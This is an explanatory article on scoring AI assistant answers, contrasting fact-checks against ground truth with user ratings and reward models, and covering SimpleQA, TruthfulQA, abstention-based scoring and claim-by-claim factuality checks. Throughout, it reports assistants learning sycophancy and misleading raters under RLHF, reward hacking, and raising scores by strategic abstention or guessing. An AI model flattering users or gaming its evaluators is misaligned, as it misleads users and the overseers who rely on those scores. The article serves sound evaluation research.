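# Judging AI assistant answers by fact-checking against ground truth and by user ratings of helpfulness

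## Two ways to score an assistant's answer

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude commonly use two methods to tell good answers from bad ones. One compares the content of an answer with independently established facts. The other asks people how helpful they found the answer, and developers often train a second model to predict these ratings. The two methods can give opposite results on the same answer. Either can also work well enough for comparing assistants but fail when developers use it to train one.

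### A worked case

Suppose a user asks whether you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. One assistant gives a warm answer: "What a lovely thing to wonder about! Yes, you can. The Wall runs for about 7,200 kilometres, and it is the only human-made structure visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Neil Armstrong picked it out from the lunar surface in 1969. If you ever go, try the restored sections near Beijing." Another gives a short one: "No. From that distance the naked eye can't pick out anything people have built."

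The short answer is right. According to NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005), the Wall "certainly isn't visible from the Moon", and the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean confirms that nothing man-made is visible at that scale. Scientific American's *Is China's Great Wall Visible from Space?* reports that Armstrong saw continents, lakes and splotches of white on blue, but no structures. The Moon is on average 370,000 kilometres away. Low Earth orbit begins about 160 kilometres up, more than two thousand times closer, and even from there the Wall is hard to find because its stone and clay blend into the land around it.

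Facts like these are the ground truth for the question, meaning that they are established independently of the answer and of the person rating it. A fact-checking evaluator is a procedure that scores an answer by comparing its content with a reference answer or with evidence. The simplest one for this question would compare each answer with the reference answer "No", failing the warm answer and passing the short one. A more detailed one would first split each answer into claims, or statements that can be checked one at a time. Two of the warm answer's five claims are true (the Wall's length and the restored sections near Beijing) and three are false (that the Wall is visible from the Moon, that it is the only such structure, and that Armstrong saw it). Two out of five is a low score, but it is still too generous because the answer got the user's question wrong.

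The user, by contrast, probably doesn't know the answer, and can judge the reply by little except how it reads and whether it fits what they have heard before, which may well be the myth. A 1932 Ripley's Believe It or Not! cartoon described the Wall as the only human work the eye could see from the Moon, and Chinese elementary textbooks long taught that it was visible from space. The warm answer repeats the myth in a friendly tone and includes a name, a date and a figure, while the short answer only contradicts the user.

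A user rating is a verdict by the person who asked, given here as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The warm answer could easily get a thumbs-up. If someone sees both answers side by side and picks the better one, the choice is a preference rating, which developers collect from paid annotators as well as from users.

Some users would know the right answer, and some prefer short answers. The example is designed to make the two scores disagree, so it doesn't show how often they do in practice. A low rating for the short answer would also be partly justified, because the answer is curt and explains nothing. More people would find it helpful with an added sentence about the distance and the colour of the stone. A check against the reference answer "No" would give both versions the same mark, so it would miss a real difference that the ratings capture.

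### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

People can't rate every answer an assistant writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict human ratings. It takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number, and developers fit it to give higher numbers to the answers people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train an assistant to raise that number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write many answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

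*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people often lump together as "quality". R* is what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer. R-human is the rating they can collect in practice, typically from people working under time pressure. R-train is the cheap automatic score they use in training, usually the output of a reward model. In the Great Wall case, R* depends on whether the Wall is visible from the Moon, R-human on whether this user pressed thumbs-up, and R-train on whether a model fitted to many other people's ratings would predict a thumbs-up.

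A reward model only approximates human approval, because it learns from a limited sample of questions and raters and has to reduce their varied and conflicting tastes to one number. It reproduces the raters' weaknesses and adds errors of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) documents reward models whose preferences differ systematically from those of the people they are meant to imitate.

Approval, in turn, only partly tracks correctness, and I would separate two reasons for this.

 

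User ratings can favor wrong answers for two reasons. The first is that raters miss errors. Wen and colleagues describe how people short of time take shortcuts, overlook subtle mistakes, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic (agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy). The second is that nobody asked the raters about correctness. A thumbs-up can mean "this was useful" or "this was kind". In a side-by-side comparison, the winner only has to beat the answer next to it, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. If two assistants both said that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the more charming answer won, the reward model would still learn from that win.

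Fact-checking against ground truth can rely on human judgement too, not only on machine checking. Wen and colleagues' standard of correctness, for example, usually comes from experts with no time limit. It can serve as ground truth because it doesn't depend on the impression of whoever is rating the answer.

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade answers, can score them either way, depending on the prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, in which the judge picks the better of two answers based on six factors, including accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring factual correctness alone, from 0 to 4, with the lowest band reserved for answers whose core claim is demonstrably false, as the warm answer's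 is. But a judge given this prompt is a fact-checking evaluator only if someone also supplies the facts. Without a reference answer or evidence to consult, it can rely only on its training, which probably includes a myth this widespread.

### Why developers use both

Fact-checks need a source of truth, and many requests don't have one. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. An evaluator has no reference poem to compare against. Even when there is a right answer, the check can be hard to write. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rule-based rewards, which are fixed checks of whether a final answer matches the ground truth, are hard to design for proofs or for mathematical answers with many equivalent forms.

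Users can rate any kind of answer, including a poem, a recipe or a letter of condolence. Rating takes little extra effort, since they have already read the answer. Lambert puts the cost of doing paid annotation well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. But once developers have a reward model, they can score as many further answers as they like without more annotation.

Lambert also says ratings work as well as they do because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That seems right for tone and clarity, but it is much less convincing for facts. A user who has never learned whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon is no better able to recognise the right answer than to write it. Fact-checking has the advantage here because its result doesn't depend on what the user knows.

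The result depends on the evidence consulted, however. An evaluator that consulted the old Chinese textbooks would have passed the claim that the Wall is visible from space. NASA traces the Moon theory back to "at least 1938", so an evaluator with only that page would find no support for the true claim that a cartoon had spread it in 1932. It therefore helps to call a claim "supported", rather than true, when the evidence consulted bears it out.

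Large developers combine the methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company considers when it chooses reward signals for training: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, and liked by users, and whether they follow its published rules for model behaviour. Because being correct and being liked are listed separately, somebody has to decide how much each should count.

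### Measuring with a score and training on it

Developers can use any of these evaluators in two ways. The first is to measure a finished model by collecting scores for its answers and comparing them with another model's. These scores inform a decision but don't change the model. OpenAI, for example, runs A/B tests in which a small number of users try a new model while the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

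The second job is training. In each round, the model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training procedure changes the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, so the same kind of feedback was now used for both jobs.

A score can be adequate for the first job and fail at the second. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why with a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human-driven ones. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the autonomous cars for average vehicle speed. This is a sensible proxy under ordinary human driving, since faster traffic shortens commutes. But rewarding speed alone doesn't require the cars to drive that way. If they learned to keep other drivers from joining the road, average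 speed could rise while those drivers waited.

Their definition starts from a base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving or an assistant's habits before RLHF. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true goal over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a worse result on the true goal than the base policy did. The correlation doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour that the base policy rarely or never produces, so the score and the goal can differ there by any amount.

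The same thing can happen with answers. Suppose, in an invented example, that an assistant answers 100 questions. It answers 50 in detail, mostly on subjects its training data covered well, and gets 45 right. It answers the other 50 briefly and gets 25 right. Raters who can't check the facts approve every detailed answer and no brief one. Their approval is a decent guide to correctness, since 90% of the approved answers are right, compared with 50% of the others. The correlation between approval and correctness is about 0.44. If the assistant is then trained on approval, the easiest way to raise its score is to write at length about everything. Approval rises from 50 answers to 100, while the number of correct answers stays at 70, or falls if the extra detail includes inventions like Armstrong's sighting of the Wall. Approval also no longer helps identify correct answers, because right and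 wrong answers get the same rating.

Only a fall below 70 would be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Many people use the term more loosely, for any case where a score goes up without an improvement in what it was meant to measure, which would include staying at 70.

The general principle is known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people make it the thing to aim for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a proxy gap for each question x and answer y:

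Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here r* is the true objective and r̃ is the score used in its place. Early in training, answers with high scores tend to be good. Strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is least reliable, and the model produces more answers that score well but serve the objective badly. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does poorly on new ones. Lambert stresses that an over-optimized model does score higher, on new questions as well as old. Because the problem is in the score, testing on new questions with the same evaluator won't reveal it.

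Fact-checking evaluators can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues count programmatic checkers among the imperfect proxies, because a checker that tests only the final answer doesn't assess how the model reached it. For example, a check for the word "No" would pass the answer "No, the Wall is invisible from the Moon because it lies underground."

The line between the two jobs is also somewhat blurred. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes three routes to reward hacking: changing a model's weights, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and rewriting prompts. A team that tries fifty prompts and keeps the one with the most thumbs-up ratings is optimizing for those ratings, even though it hasn't trained the model.

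One common safeguard in RLHF is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. On Laidlaw and colleagues' account, this helps because the score and the goal were known to correlate at that starting point. Another safeguard, which Wahi recommends, is to keep some evidence of quality independent of the score being optimized. This independence is hard to achieve. If developers train an assistant on thumbs-up data and then test it by collecting more of the same ratings from similar users, those users will miss the same errors, and an assistant that had learned to give the warm answer about the Great Wall would pass.

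## Grading short answers against a known correct answer

The simplest fact-check uses questions with one short, agreed answer, such as a name or a date. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions that OpenAI released in 2024, is a good place to see the procedure. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, give the example of asking which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An LLM judge, in this case a ChatGPT model with a long prompt of rules and examples, compares the model's reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

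- **Correct**, if the reply contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Wout Weghorst" passes, and so does a sentence that adds the minutes of the goals.
- **Incorrect**, if anything in the reply contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" fails.
- **Not attempted**, if the reply neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, as with "I don't know".

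The judge is given the reference answer, so it only has to decide whether two short texts agree. This is much easier than deciding whether a statement is true, and it requires no knowledge of football. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two.

### Where the reference answers come from

A reference answer can be wrong. For SimpleQA, one human annotator wrote each question with an answer and a link to a supporting page, and a second answered the question without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two different websites. Annotators also had to avoid questions whose answers change over time or that have several defensible answers, for example by asking "which city" rather than "where".

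SimpleQA includes a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday factual questions wrong.

A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and found that the judge was mistaken on 15. On another 13, the annotator had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 came from faults in the data. Some questions were ambiguous, some had reputable sources that contradicted each other, and some had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate of the whole set at about 3%.

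The 3% figure may be too low. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed were repetitive rather than wrong (119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded), or relied on websites whose publishers restrict how AI companies use their pages. But when they compared sources for the 1,218 questions left at that stage, they dropped 145 (12%) because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Part of the gap between 3% and 12% comes from how they had chosen those 1,218. When choosing among overlapping questions, they favored ones that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and a question with a faulty reference answer is very likely to be one of those.

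Haas and colleagues also changed how the judge handles numbers. The original prompt required a match to the last significant figure, so the judge failed a reply that gave Edinburgh Castle 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new reference answers include an acceptable range of about 1% either way for most medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones, while small counts must match exactly. Together, the source checks and the ranges raised the headline score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model.

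TruthfulQA, an older set of 817 questions, tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions such as the Great Wall myth. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions, along with several true and several false reference answers for each and a supporting source. Two outside researchers then checked samples. One saw a true and a false reference answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with the authors about which was true on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access, and the authors marked 6% of those answers false. Lin and colleagues suspect that the outsiders made some mistakes because they were short of time, so the real rate of disagreement could be lower.

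The best-known fault in TruthfulQA is in its multiple-choice version. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it with the question hidden. The tree compares the options and, for example, rules out two that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. Lin and colleagues responded with a corrected version, and *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that models score about the same on both, which suggests that they weren't relying on the trick. Grading free-text replies avoids the problem because there are no options to compare.

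Reference answers can also go out of date. The rules for SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, a similar question set in the suite described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), guard against this. TruthfulQA is more vulnerable, and according to *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), researchers still use it widely but nobody has systematically updated it.

### Raising a score by declining to answer

With three grades, a single percentage can't describe a model's performance. Suppose it faces N questions, gets C right and I wrong, and declines D. Three measures follow:

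accuracy = C / N

abstention rate = D / N

accuracy on attempted questions = C / (C + I)

A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions without learning anything. For example, a hypothetical model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right has an accuracy of 40% on both attempted questions and all questions. Its developers then tell it to decline when unsure, and it declines the 50 questions it is least sure of, including 10 it would have got right. It now has 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so its accuracy on attempted questions rises to 60% while its accuracy on all questions falls to 30%. If it answered only the ten questions it was most sure of and got nine right, the two figures would be 90% and 9%.

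This only works if the model can identify its doubtful answers to some extent, since declining at random would leave accuracy on attempted questions at about 40%. When Wei and colleagues prompted several models to state their confidence as a percentage, answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, although the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' actual accuracy.

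The improvement has some value for users, who get 20 wrong answers from the more cautious model instead of the original's 60. But it comes from caution, and anyone who sees only the 60% could easily conclude that the model knows more.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, but the newer model was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

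Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They tested a small open model whose developers had trained it with KnowRL, a method that gives some reward for abstention. Following the developers' protocol, they counted only attempted questions. Before this training, the model declined 10.2% of 500 SimpleQA questions and got nine right, for a score of 2.00%. After the training, it declined 93.0% and got two right, for a score of 5.71%. The score nearly tripled even though the model gave fewer right answers. The 5.71% is also very uncertain because it is based on only 35 attempts, and one more right answer would have raised it to 8.57%.

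SimpleQA's headline number is meant to prevent this. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, which works out as:

F = 2C / (N + C + I)

A model can no longer score well by declining nearly everything, since the invented model's F-score drops to 16% when it answers only ten questions. But its F-score is 40% whether it answers everything or declines half, even though declining half cuts its wrong answers from 60 to 20. The F-score also encourages guessing, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Each extra attempt adds one to the bottom of the fraction and, if the answer is right, two to the top. A guess therefore raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains by answering anything it is more than 20% sure of.

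### Taking points off for wrong answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, attributes much of this guessing to how tests score "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, declining to answer can never score better than guessing, however unlikely the guess is to be right. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point that it would forgo by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper covers give no credit for "I don't know".

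The paper's remedy is to add an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, answering is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t, so the best strategy for maximizing a model's score is to follow the instruction.

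If t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) For a model that is 60% sure of an answer, the expected score is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering and 0 for declining, so it should decline. At 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under plain accuracy, the expected score at 60% would be 0.6 points for answering and 0 for declining.

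India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and Wei and colleagues suggested a penalty for SimpleQA. The 2025 paper adds that the question itself should state the threshold. Otherwise, a model can't adjust its answers to the size of the penalty, and one that often abstains may do well under a penalty of 9 but lose to one that guesses more under a penalty of 1. The paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that this harm varies too much between uses and users for such a penalty to be practical. It argues that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the test-taker is told what it is.

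The rule assumes that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives its answers 80% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. With t = 0.75, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points each time. This is a realistic possibility, given the overconfidence that Wei and colleagues measured. A low score under the rule can therefore mean that a model has little knowledge or that its confidence is inaccurate, and developers would need the accuracy and abstention figures to find out which.

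AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a similar penalty. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how an automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and filters out ambiguous ones, leaving people to review the results. Before each question, the model gets an instruction to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. An LLM judge then sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not answered (a), and the index is:

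100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer cancels a right one. This is the same as a penalty of 1, or t = 0.5, except that partially correct answers score 0. Total scores run from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would get 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

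The launch results show how much the penalty for wrong answers matters. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, and had the top index score, 4.8. Even Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model with 16% accuracy, scored higher on the index than GPT-5, at about −6 compared with about −10, because it declined to answer so often.

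Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which covers only the questions a model failed to get fully right. GPT-5's rate was 81%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 81% of those questions and declined or gave a partly correct answer to the rest.

Haas and colleagues' results for SimpleQA Verified show the same reshuffling. The table gives their figures in percent, and its last column subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as the AA-Omniscience index does.

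| Model | Accuracy | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 1.1 | 43.6 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 5.4 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 3.1 | 69.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 | −41.3 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 3.5 | 73.5 | 23.8 | 23.4 | −50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 64.5 | 16.3 | 54.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
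| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 59.6 | 23.1 | 42.8 | 24.6 | −5.8 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Flash is clearly ahead on accuracy, but Opus is far ahead once wrong answers lose points. Someone who always checks the answers might reasonably prefer Flash because it gives a right answer more often, while Opus is the better choice for someone who acts on answers without checking them.

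All of these models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, including the model in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The table shows how the measures differ and shouldn't be used to rank today's assistants. It also covers memory alone, because Haas and colleagues switched off search and other tools. They note that models score almost perfectly on the same questions with tools switched on.

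### How much depends on the judge

All these measures depend on correct grades, and raters can easily confuse wrong answers with abstentions. Human raters in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) marked many replies as incorrect that only asked for missing information, such as which team the user meant, although the study's rules counted these as abstentions. Two raters both graded 19 such replies and marked all of them incorrect, so the usual check on whether raters agree would not have revealed the error. After reviewing 468 replies with AI help, the researchers reclassified 247 as abstentions and replaced the figures they had already published.

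LLM judges have trouble with the same kinds of replies. Haas and colleagues ran the original SimpleQA judge ten times on each reply, with its randomness increased, and read the replies whose grades varied most. Some gave the right answer with extra information or a correction to the question. Others gave a number that was nearly right, said that the information didn't exist, or hedged without quite refusing. The revised prompt tells the judge to grade only the part of the reply that answers the question. It also treats a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing many guesses.

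Amatya and colleagues measured how much grades change when a different model does the judging. They graded replies from six versions of a small Llama model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, then graded the same replies again with gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI. Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades changed.

The effect on overall accuracy was much smaller. The new judge was more lenient and raised the six accuracy figures by 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points. Many of the changed grades must have cancelled out or moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy. The new judge also left up to 58 of the 817 replies ungraded, which Amatya and colleagues excluded from its figures. The two versions that had done far worse than the others under GPT-4o still did, but the top two, which had been 1.1 points apart, swapped places. A gap of 20 points between two models on TruthfulQA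 probably doesn't depend on the judge, but a gap of two or three points might. When developers use different judges, differences of less than about five points between their figures aren't reliable.

SimpleQA accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. One likely reason is that its answers are names, dates and numbers, which leave less room for interpretation than a sentence about a misconception. Another is that these small models answered only 3–5% of the questions correctly, so there were few correct grades to dispute.

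The two judges also may not have been equally good. Jackson and colleagues considered gpt-oss-120b as a grader for AA-Omniscience but chose a Gemini model because its grades were closer to those of human graders. Their questions were different, but the way to find out which judge to trust when two disagree is to make the same kind of comparison, with people grading a sample of the replies that both judges graded.

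## Checking a long answer claim by claim

A model that does well on short questions may still make mistakes further into a long answer, such as a biography or an explanation. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies written by three AI systems and found more errors in the later parts than in the earlier ones. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information each, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it didn't.

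Evaluators for long answers therefore check each claim separately. Suppose, in an invented example, that an assistant writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. Her life is a candle in a dark room." A typical evaluator would process this in six steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** The second sentence contains two claims, one for each prize. The first is right and the second is wrong, because Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911.
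2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", since a search engine can't tell who "she" is.
3. **Drop what nobody can check.** The sentence about the candle goes.
4. **Retrieve evidence** for each remaining claim, for example by searching the web.
5. **Give a verdict.** A language model reads the claim and the evidence and decides whether the evidence bears the claim out.
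6. **Combine the verdicts.** The evidence supports two of the three claims, so factual precision is 67%.

### How the method developed

In the first version of FActScore, Min and colleagues split biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. A language model drafted the list and freelancers corrected it. Other freelancers compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the request. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts marked as supported. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity's search-based assistant 71.5%. These figures leave out the biographies that the systems declined to write (14% for ChatGPT), so a system could raise its score by declining the hard ones, just as it could raise its accuracy on attempted questions.

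Min and colleagues scored facts against a named source rather than against truth in general, because sources conflict and users trust different ones. Their formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting the first and third assumptions, but the second is doubtful even there, since a wrong profession matters more than a wrong middle name.

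Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which language models split the answer into facts and judge each one against retrieved Wikipedia passages. It estimated the human scores with an error of less than 2%. They used it on 6,500 more answers, which would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024 and extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps after the answer is split into claims: a language model rewrites each claim to remove vague references, and it filters out claims that aren't relevant enough to check. FActScore didn't rewrite claims, so it could produce ones like "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify the person. SAFE also introduced a target number of claims, K, so that very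 short answers would no longer get top scores.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) changed what counts as a claim in *VERISCORE*. They objected that FActScore and SAFE extract every statement, including those that are trivial or impossible to check. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". SAFE also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so an answer could gain or lose four points on it: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

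VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. The extracting model processes the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after as context, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims. VeriScore extracted about two verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, but only 0.03 from its short stories.

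Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of the worst claims. However, they report that it also removes claims worth verifying.

VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

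### How big a claim should be

VeriScore keeps details such as dates inside the claim, so the whole claim fails if one detail is wrong. In the Curie example, the assistant gets no credit for correctly saying that she won the chemistry prize, because it gave the wrong year.

Splitting claims further can also remove details needed to check them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An evaluator that shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses the year and the exclusion. If its search then returns a total that includes the overseas departments, it may reject a correct statement.

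The TriQua method keeps the details attached to each claim but scores them separately. It stores the core of the claim as a "base triple" of subject, relation and object, here (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and adds "qualifiers" for the year and the exclusion. The search query and the verdict model's input both contain all of these parts, and the model marks any part that is wrong. Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and repeated units count once.

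For Curie, this could give three triples (her birth in Warsaw and the two prizes), each with a year as its qualifier. Five of these six units are right, so the same answer scores 83%, compared with 67% when each claim passes or fails as a whole. A reader who wants to know which prizes Curie won might prefer the first score, while someone compiling a timeline might prefer the second.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods' scores with human scores for 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore. With their main checking model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points on average and VeriScore's by 9.0. TriQua's advantage is small, and the test may favour it because the human scores, like TriQua's, came from counting small units.

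Splitting doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims that came with the relevant evidence, so the evaluator only had to decide whether the evidence supported each one. The same model did slightly better when it judged the claims whole (an F1 score of 86.2 out of 100) than when it used TriQua (85.9) or VeriScore (83.6). A smaller model scored about four points higher when it judged them whole than when it used TriQua. Splitting introduces mistakes, and one wrongly rejected piece was enough to fail the whole claim. The evaluator didn't search for evidence in this test, so the results don't show whether smaller claims help it find better evidence.

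### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose an evaluator extracts T claims from an answer and finds support for S of them. Its factual precision is:

P = S / T

Precision alone rewards saying very little, since an answer with one safe claim can score 100%. Evaluators therefore also compare the number of supported claims with the target K:

R_K = min(1, S / K)

They then take the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

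F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

If no claims are supported, F1@K is set to 0.

A short answer can score higher than a long one on precision but lower on F1@20. For example, with K = 20, an answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision and recall of 16/20 = 0.80, so its F1@20 is also 0.80. An answer to the same question with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of only 4/20 = 0.20, so its F1@20 is 2 × 1.00 × 0.20 / 1.20 = 0.33.

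The word "recall" is a little misleading here. It normally means the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody has listed the relevant facts. R_K counts any supported claim, even one that doesn't address the question.

When S is below K, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

This score has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so here too, any guess with a chance of success above half the current score raises it on average. The first answer above scores 0.80, so it would gain on average from another claim with more than a 40% chance of being supported. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise further, and another claim raises the score only if it improves precision.

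Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers and that it is debatable whether longer is always better.

### Scoring claims or whole answers

A stricter evaluator could pass an answer only if every claim in it is correct. This gives a very different picture of the same assistant. Suppose that each of its claims has a 98% chance of being correct and that errors occur independently. The chance that an answer with 30 claims has no errors is then:

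0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

An assistant with 98% accuracy per claim would therefore make at least one mistake in about 45% of its answers.

Errors probably aren't independent. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name, for example, will get many facts wrong in one biography and perhaps none in the next. When errors cluster like this, more than 55% of answers would be free of errors at the same accuracy per claim.

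Scoring a whole answer as pass or fail is useful to someone who wants to rely on the answer without checking it, but less useful for comparing weaker models, because nearly all their long answers fail. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10%. Pass-or-fail scoring would give both zero.

Claim-level scoring can hide a serious mistake. If an answer about a medicine makes 29 correct claims and one dangerous error about the dose, its precision is still 97%.

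### Errors in splitting the answer

Amatya and colleagues used VeriScore to compare the same six Llama models, one untrained and five trained with different methods for improving factual accuracy. They also tested how much the scores depended on the evaluator. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

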